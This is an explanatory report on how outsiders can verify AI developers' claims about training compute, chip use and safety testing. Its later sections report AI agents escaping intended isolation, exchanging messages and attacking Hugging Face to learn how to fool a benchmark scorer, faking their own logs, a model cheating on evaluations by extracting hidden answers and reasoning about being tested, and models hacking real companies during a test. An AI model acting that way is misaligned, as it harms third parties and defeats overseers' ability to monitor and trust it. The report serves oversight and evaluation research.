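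The bill does set an upper limit on the computation, because even at full speed the chips could not have performed more than 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a cautious checker would put the limit at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Measurements of utilisation would narrow the range. If the provider had logged 40% utilisation throughout, the developer would have to explain another 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a provider without such logs could assume a standard figure or estimate utilisation from power use. But assuming 40% would not help resolve this dispute, because the dispute is about utilisation.

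The electricity supplier could support the developer's claims about the number of chips and the dates. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so this cluster would need about 16 megawatts, or 21 gigawatt-hours over the 54 days. It would be harder for the supplier to show that the chips were used for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a government were trying to hide it.

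The model provides another check. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters would need 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 8.3 trillion tokens, and 3.0 × 10²⁵ to train on 25 trillion. An auditor with access to the model can count its parameters, but also needs to know how much data the developer used. A data vendor might confirm that it licensed half a trillion tokens to the developer, but would not know how much text the developer had collected from the web or how many times it had trained on the same text.

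### Suppliers that are missing or have an interest

Some developers don't use an outside cloud provider. Google trains models on chips it designed, in data centres it runs, so its cloud business would be confirming its own company's claim. An auditor could still ask the chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier, but neither has logs of how Google used the chips or the electricity.

Other developers rent computing power from their own shareholders. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and supply it too. A shareholder could lose money if its answer to a regulator led the regulator to delay a model. Its ordinary invoices are probably better evidence than a letter it writes for the regulator, because provider and customer have opposite interests in the number of hours billed.

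A chip maker's records may also name a buyer who is not the user. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment, according to Barik, in *Jensen Huang Row*. The US government suspects it of helping to move advanced chips to China in breach of American export rules. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited its premises.

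Yet a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Tom's Hardware adds, in *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, that Nvidia said the Commerce Department had given permission to ship to Megaspeed.

Nvidia was a source of evidence in this case, but it also had something to lose. In late summer 2025 its general counsel telephoned the official in charge of export controls to ask about the investigation. In the following weeks the official's staff had to send requests to Nvidia through him or get his approval first, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The agency says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

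American export law also gives chip makers a reason not to ask too many questions. Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it knew the distributor meant to divert them. Official guidance tries to counter this by forbidding exporters from deliberately avoiding information, as Avellar and Grunewald explain.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous for the low costs it reported for its models. Its technical report on V3, a model it released in December 2024, put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of better chips in 2022, but the United States restricted the H800 too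 in 2023. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on R1, again mainly on H800s, according to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). R1 builds on V3, so this figure covers only the additional training.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is an estimate based on an assumed price, so a cloud provider would have no invoice for that sum to confirm. Outsiders can at least check whether the reported numbers are consistent. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. H800s running at their 16-bit peak for the reported 2.8 million GPU-hours could perform about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported figures therefore imply a utilisation of about 33%, which is plausible.

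This makes it less likely that DeepSeek carelessly invented the number of hours. But outsiders can check only the number of parameters, because DeepSeek published the model. It could have understated both the tokens and the hours, and the figures would still agree. The calculation also doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on failed runs and other research, which matters more for estimating the cost of competing with American developers.

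Nvidia has supported DeepSeek's account of its chips. In June 2025, after an American official accused DeepSeek of evading export controls, Nvidia told Reuters that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not the more powerful H100s. Nvidia would know what it had sold to DeepSeek directly, but not necessarily what DeepSeek had bought or rented through others. Nvidia also had a reason to support DeepSeek's account, since evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

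Nvidia may have known more about DeepSeek's work than an ordinary seller would. In January 2026 a House of Representatives committee said that Nvidia's own documents revealed "extensive technical support that enabled DeepSeek", according to Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is ‘powering Chinese military’*. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, which addressed the allegation about military use but did not show which chips DeepSeek had trained on.

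In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is banned from selling to China. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official's claim is consistent with DeepSeek's earlier statements, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and a later model on Blackwells.

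The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. This makes the accusation hard to disprove, since a model without such signs would fit both the official's account and DeepSeek's innocence.

The official also said that DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation, meaning that it had trained its model with the help of American companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar allegations. They are well placed to check, because they log the questions customers send to their models. But they also compete with DeepSeek, so an outsider would want to see the logs.

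Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. If such traces prove reliable, a checker could identify the type of chip without relying on the buyer or the seller. The traces would not show where the chips were or who owned them, and both matter legally. Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries, which is not necessarily illegal, as Barik points out. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials also feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells would therefore not prove its critics' claim that the chips were smuggled.

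### Making cloud providers report large runs

Governments could require every cloud provider to report how much computation its large customers used, just as employers report wages. Governments could then compare each developer's total with what it had declared.

The United States has considered a limited version. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report certain large training runs by foreign customers. The department published a draft in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

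As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Commerce Department can still attach conditions on cloud use to chip export licences. Americans may also need a licence to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a country under an American arms embargo. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in the summer of 2026, would let the department regulate remote use of chips more generally.

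Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report twice a year how many FLOP each customer has used, with billing and utilisation records as evidence. To limit the burden, the reports could cover only customers above some threshold in high-risk countries. A customer might divide its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald judge the idea moderately effective, but nobody has tested it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed also include reports on how companies use their computing power.

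Reports from computing providers could reveal rented computation that a developer had not declared. For example, a developer might declare one run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP while three providers report that it used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The difference may be innocent, because developers also use chips to run experiments and serve users, but the authorities would know to ask about it. They would not have a total for a developer that owned all its chips, unless the law required owners to report as well.

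### Repeating part of the training

A developer's own technical records can provide evidence about the training data and method that its suppliers don't have. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, and the developer regularly saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Someone with two checkpoints, the data used between them and the training code can repeat that part of the training from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second.

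*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to do this without repeating the whole run:

1. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of all the checkpoints from that pass and records it where nobody can alter it.
2. The checker picks segments at random, using a random number that did not exist when the developer recorded the fingerprint. The developer therefore can't prepare only the segments that the checker will choose.
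3. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, which saves storage.
4. The checker uses the fingerprint to confirm that the saved files are the original ones, and then repeats the steps.
5. The checker compares the two results. Rounding differs slightly between computers, so the checker allows a small gap, judged against how far the parameters moved during the segment.

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is about

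1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a checker repeats 20 of a run's 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 10% of them, the checker has about an 88% chance of choosing at least one falsified segment. If the developer has falsified 1%, the chance is only 18%. Repeating 20 segments takes 2% of the original computation. For the 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, that would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 18 days at 40% utilisation.

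Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The checker needs the model's parameters, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Rival countries would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Cryptographic proofs could reduce this problem by letting the developer show the checker that it performed the computation correctly, without revealing the parameters or the data. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes its own method of checking selected parts of a run, notes that such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

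### Checking the training data

Repeating a segment of training shows that the declared data would produce the declared result. Researchers have also looked for evidence that a model learned from particular data that takes less computation to check. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method called proof of training data. A model tends to predict a piece of text a little better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. A checker with a series of checkpoints can therefore sample pieces of text and test whether the model's predictions of each one improved when the developer says the model trained on it.

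The checker again needs the checkpoints and the data, but only has to run the model on samples, which takes much less computation than training. The method is better at confirming most of the data than at ruling out a small addition. Baker and colleagues see a similar limit in methods for overseeing large-scale computation. These methods might verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, because training on the last few examples takes so little computation.

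Data vendors could confirm that a developer had trained a model on their data, and not just bought it. A vendor can put subtle marks in its data before selling it, then test whether the model shows signs of having learned them. *OVIG* lists several such techniques. If the test found nothing, the developer might still have used the data, since the marks might have been too faint.

A signed record made during training could cover more of the data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself and then issues a signed list of the dataset, the settings and the finished model, with a digital fingerprint of each file. A checker can later confirm that nobody has changed the files. But the fingerprints don't reveal whether the developer described the data falsely, for instance by calling private data public. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

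### Records from chips and data centres

In hardware attestation, the report of what software a chip ran comes from the chip instead of the developer. The chip starts only with approved system software and holds a secret key that the developer can't read. It signs a record of its work with this key, and a checker can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program they have both approved without either seeing the other's data.

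Companies already sell chips with some of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic. However, Baker and colleagues expect a capable attacker could break the current versions, and think insecure chips might need replacing. For older chips, they see more promise in separate monitoring devices that a data centre could add later. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one in less than two years.

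Users of these records must also trust whoever made the chip or device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such devices, recommend that international staff oversee the factories and thoroughly test a random sample of the output. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every 1,000 produced would give a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

Other proposals would monitor the data centre from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. Power meters could provide a separate estimate of how much work the chips did, to compare with the total in the developer's records.

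Location checks on chips would be easier to introduce. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The Chip Security Act, which passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips.

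Inspectors can also visit and compare serial numbers, but seeing the equipment is not always enough. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly used dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | Maturity | Main limit |
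|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments | Checkpoints, data and code | A few per cent of the run, plus a secure place to do it | Research | Covers only the declared run |
| Proof of training data | Checkpoints and data | Low if the checker uses samples | Research | May miss small additions |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the developer | Very high for large models | Research | Cost |
| Hardware attestation | Chips with secure keys and software | Some chips may need replacing | On sale, but probably not secure enough | Relies on the chip's maker and its security |
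| Network and power monitoring | Trusted equipment in the data centre | New equipment, and computers to analyse the records | Early development | Covers only known data centres |
| Location checks | Signed replies from chips | Up to $12.5 million a year, plus development | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |

Developers could use several of these methods in audits of their own training runs without waiting for a treaty. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to have access to training processes and to records of how a company allocates computing power. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could repeat segments of a training run on the developer's premises, which would be much easier than building a data centre that rival governments both trust.

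### Why "no other run" is the hardest claim

Every method in the table starts from a run, chip or data centre the checker knows about. To confirm there was no other large run, a checker has to account for all the time on the developer's known chips and establish that it had no other chips. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because a developer could fail either one while passing the other.

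Even good records of known chips can leave a lot of computation unexplained. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and can account for 95% of their time over a year. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working all year, which at 40% utilisation could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as the run in the cloud provider's example. Larger developers need more exact records because the same percentage gap represents more computation.

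Financial records can help show whether the developer had other chips. About 3,250 H100s could complete a run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million. An auditor who matched all of a small company's payments with its bank statements would probably notice a payment of that size. In the accounts of a developer that spends billions on computing, it could pass as an ordinary expense. A run that someone else paid for would not appear in the developer's accounts.

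An international agreement would have to rule out undeclared runs by anyone, which requires counting chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That is about 300 times as many as the 90-day run would need, if the chips were as fast as H100s. To rule out such a run by counting, inspectors could miss no more than about one chip in 6,200.

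Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. Satellites can usually detect a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. The 3,250 chips would draw only about 3 megawatts, and their cooling equipment might look like that of a hospital or a hotel. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because many ordinary businesses use as much power.

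Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. In its early years the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the agency then began to consider a wider range of information about each country.

The supply chain is the most promising source of such information for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factories and follow them to registered data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes comparing the clusters that owners declare with records of chip sales, and letting international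 inspectors check samples of those records. Like third-party reporting for tax, the comparison could reveal an owner who had declared nothing, as long as the sellers reported honestly.

Chips sold before the counting began would be harder to find, since some have already passed through several resellers. The count would also have to become more exact over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A number of missing chips too small to matter now could be enough for a dangerous run in a few years.

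## Can outsiders confirm what a developer says about its safety tests?

Outsiders can repeat some of a developer's safety tests and judge whether the results support its conclusions. They can seldom confirm that the developer has reported every result, because they usually see only what it shows them. Even a complete and honest set of results may not confirm a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

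### What "we tested it and it is safe" implies

A developer that says "we tested it and it is safe" is making five claims, and an external evaluator needs a different kind of access to check each one.

| Claim | What an evaluator could attest | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | The evaluator watched it, or repeated it and got a similar result | The model, the questions and the scoring rules |
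| It tested the model it released | The two versions are identical | Both versions, or digital fingerprints of them |
| The testers had enough time, access and skill | Other methods did not get much more out of the model | A version without safeguards, good tools and enough time |
| It reported all the results | The published results match the internal records | Complete logs of test runs, and staff to question |
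| The results justify the conclusion | The test measures the danger, and the reasoning is sound | The test design, the results and the developer's threshold for "safe" |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes several of these checks in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Someone who reviews only a test's design may notice that a supposed test of bioweapons skill measures general knowledge of microbiology, but will miss a bug in the scoring. Repeating the test may reveal the bug, but it requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to get.

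Reviewers can also object if a developer dismisses results that contradict its conclusion, but only if the documents mention those results. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information they need. This protects trade secrets but makes unreported tests harder to find.

Suppose a model's answers vary so much that it has a 30% chance of scoring below the danger threshold each time someone runs a test. A developer that runs the test ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring score, and could publish only that one. An evaluator who repeated the test would have a 70% chance of getting a worrying score, so repeating the test can expose this kind of selection. Repeating it would not reveal that the developer had also run a different test and did not publish the result.

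### One model, several scores

In September 2026 an outside organisation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. Both scores were correct. The benchmark measures general ability rather than safety, but measuring dangerous abilities raises the same problem.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

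The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard score is for comparing models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

Readers can easily confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

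When a model's score on a safety test depends on its settings, the higher score is usually more relevant, because a determined criminal will use the best set-up available. But developers have a stronger incentive to check whether a test missed some of a model's ability when a low score is embarrassing. OpenAI was "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and investigated (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A low score on a test of bioweapons skill would be good news for a developer, so it would have less reason to suspect the settings. An outside evaluator is useful here because it has no product to launch.

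An older dispute was about which version of a model the developer had tested. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, measured the released o3 at about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computation, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Both figures could therefore have been correct, but OpenAI's did not describe the model that customers received.

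Sometimes the evaluator can't settle on a single figure either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

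| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the level of ability in AI research that OpenAI classes as "Critical". It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. METR's agreement with OpenAI therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own data.

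### The attack on Hugging Face

Outsiders can also check what developers report about accidents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, though they did not know which model had carried it out. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Fatimah's report for the German broadcaster DW, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

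As a counterparty, Hugging Face could confirm the break-in from its own logs, but only OpenAI could match the intruder to its own agents. OpenAI might have disclosed the attack even without Hugging Face's announcement, but after it, OpenAI could no longer keep the whole incident private.

OpenAI then invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

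The investigation also corrected the first account of why the agents broke in. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's July statement as saying that they did it to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The researchers depended on OpenAI for their evidence because they could ask for more data but could not search its systems directly. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft reports that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had.

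To test whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself because some transcripts had gaps. Auditors use the same technique to look for hidden debts, picking suppliers from one list and checking for them in another. The test is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. There was some outside support, since the transcripts matched Hugging Face's report that it cut off the intruders on 13 July.

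The transcripts were not fully trustworthy. Agents had learned to make a log show a different command from the one they had run, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but successful tampering would have been harder to find.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. Its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and METR could not rule out that some were deliberately misleading. A future investigation could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

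### What outsiders checked and what they took on trust

METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the claims in it. Readers who know that independent researchers investigated the attack might assume the researchers verified more than they did.

| Claim | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol has not reached "Critical" ability in AI research | METR agreed, partly on the basis of OpenAI's benchmark scores |
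| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | METR estimated this from records that OpenAI supplied |
| The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release | METR reported this as OpenAI's statement |
| Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Outside METR's remit; OpenAI had hired advisers to check its account of the intrusion |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident | METR did not test this |

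OpenAI (2026) says the hired advisers included the security company CrowdStrike. The claim about safeguards is a section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It matters to anyone using OpenAI's products because, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company attributes the attack to models "operating under reduced safeguards". METR thought one of the missing safeguards, a filter for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But METR did not test this, and a filter could block many actions without detecting the whole incident.

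METR also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and barred even its own researchers from accessing it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

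### The Gemini breaches

The public learned about another set of break-ins much later. In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for developers, evaluated Google's Gemini. Gemini had internet access by mistake during the test and broke into the systems of three real companies.

In one case, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to get in. In the other two cases, it found login details in public online files, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says the model stopped each time.

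Irregular told the affected developers in late July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches from the same series of tests. Google made sure that the three companies Gemini had hacked were aware, but it did not publicly confirm the breaches until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

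Google believed the breaches did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued its safety checks had worked as intended. If Gemini did stop by itself, its behaviour was less alarming than that of Anthropic's Claude, which ETV Bharat says carried on after realising that the companies were real. But outsiders could not assess Google's argument while they did not know about the breaches. In early September, someone comparing the four developers' public statements might have concluded that only Google's model had stayed within its test.

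Irregular, Google and the three companies all knew something about what had happened, but none of them was a neutral witness. Google had a product to protect, a company that has been hacked may prefer to avoid publicity, and Irregular's own test had caused the problem. An outside evaluator is independent of the developer's results only when its own mistakes are not part of what it has to report.

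### What contracts let evaluators say

An evaluator that finds a problem may not be free to publish it. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can therefore influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

METR is unusual in describing the terms on which it tests a model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would look only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation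 as "robust formal oversight".

METR and OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work on the Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. OpenAI cut some details of how the internal model was trained and used, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. METR's published statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important without an agreed explanation.

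This statement lets readers learn whether a cut matters without revealing what was cut. An evaluator with no right to make one can only stay silent, and silence is hard to interpret. Suppose ten evaluators test a developer's models, three find serious problems, and the developer blocks those three reports. The public sees seven honest, favourable reports, but would need to know that ten evaluations took place to interpret them.

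An evaluator can also feel pressure because an AI developer can withhold future access, much as the factories in Gujarat could withhold the next year's fee from a strict auditor. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, although it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

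Some control over publication is reasonable. A report might reveal trade secrets or explain how to bypass a safeguard, and METR itself supports letting developers check for such details. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Under these terms, developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

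Contracts could also guarantee the evaluator's right to disclose that an evaluation took place and whether the developer blocked any findings. For incidents like the Gemini breaches, they could let the evaluator publish a basic account after a fixed period, such as 30 days. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

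### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

Better contracts would not help with claims that tests cannot settle in principle. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that AI models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Evaluators mostly observe what a model does in tests. A model that hides an objective whenever it is being tested would produce the same results as a model without one, so someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the model had such an objective should still think so after a million answers that show no sign of it.

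The argument does not apply to every safety claim. If a model refuses all 3,000 randomly chosen requests for help with a weapon, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. The evaluator does not need to know why the model refuses. Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing works well for limited claims like this one and for checking whether a model has a particular ability.

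Real models may not hide their objectives perfectly, so repeated testing could expose them. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in 1% of tests, 500 independent tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it. But the tests would not be independent if the model could recognise them. A model that recognised every test would pass all 500, just as colluding customers would confirm a false balance however many letters the auditor sent.

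GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence for both sides. METR observed it reasoning about being in an evaluation, so it may be able to recognise tests. But its cheating was fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it misbehaving inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because monitoring that catches minor misbehaviour would probably catch worse.

METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. It says that finding out which had happened would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that an ordinary test before release would not be enough.

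Another approach is to look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes while answering. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a separate blind exercise, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at uncovering its hidden objectives than a team with more limited access.

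Those error rates are good, but if deception were rare, most flagged responses would still be honest. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would also flag 999 honest responses, so investigators would review more than ten false alarms for each real case. The probe also has to work on kinds of deception that its designers had no examples of.

Critics object that these methods are too immature to rely on, and that they might only replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A developer could even train a model to produce the pattern that a probe looks for, without making it any safer. Seth and Sankarapu regard the risk of swapping one weak kind of evidence for another as the strongest objection to their proposal. Their answer is to require three kinds of evidence to agree:

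- a probe that detects when a safety rule applies;
- an experiment in which altering particular parts of the model weakens the safe behaviour;
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.

If that doesn't work, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

Other researchers would avoid the question of hidden objectives. They would design controls around the model so that even a hostile one could do little harm, then test those controls by attacking them. Outsiders would then need to check the controls, which they know how to do, rather than the model's inner workings. Seth and Sankarapu see the two approaches as complementary. Such controls can be hard to build, however. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped a system that OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

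Seth and Sankarapu's logical argument is stronger than their account of what governments require. They surveyed 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, but compared only four of their entries with the original legal texts. They also point out that a developer may be able to satisfy a law with its own documents, even if no outsider could verify the underlying claim. A regulator that accepts such documents has not required proof that hidden objectives are absent, although the public may think it has.

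### Tests inside protected hardware

Attestable audits address the narrower problem of proving that a particular test took place. They combine hardware attestation with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The developer sends the model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions in the same way. Neither can read the other's files.
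3. The enclave runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The hardware signs a record containing the score and digital fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program.
5. Anyone can check the signature. If the developer later allows a check of the model it has released, an inspector can compare the fingerprints.

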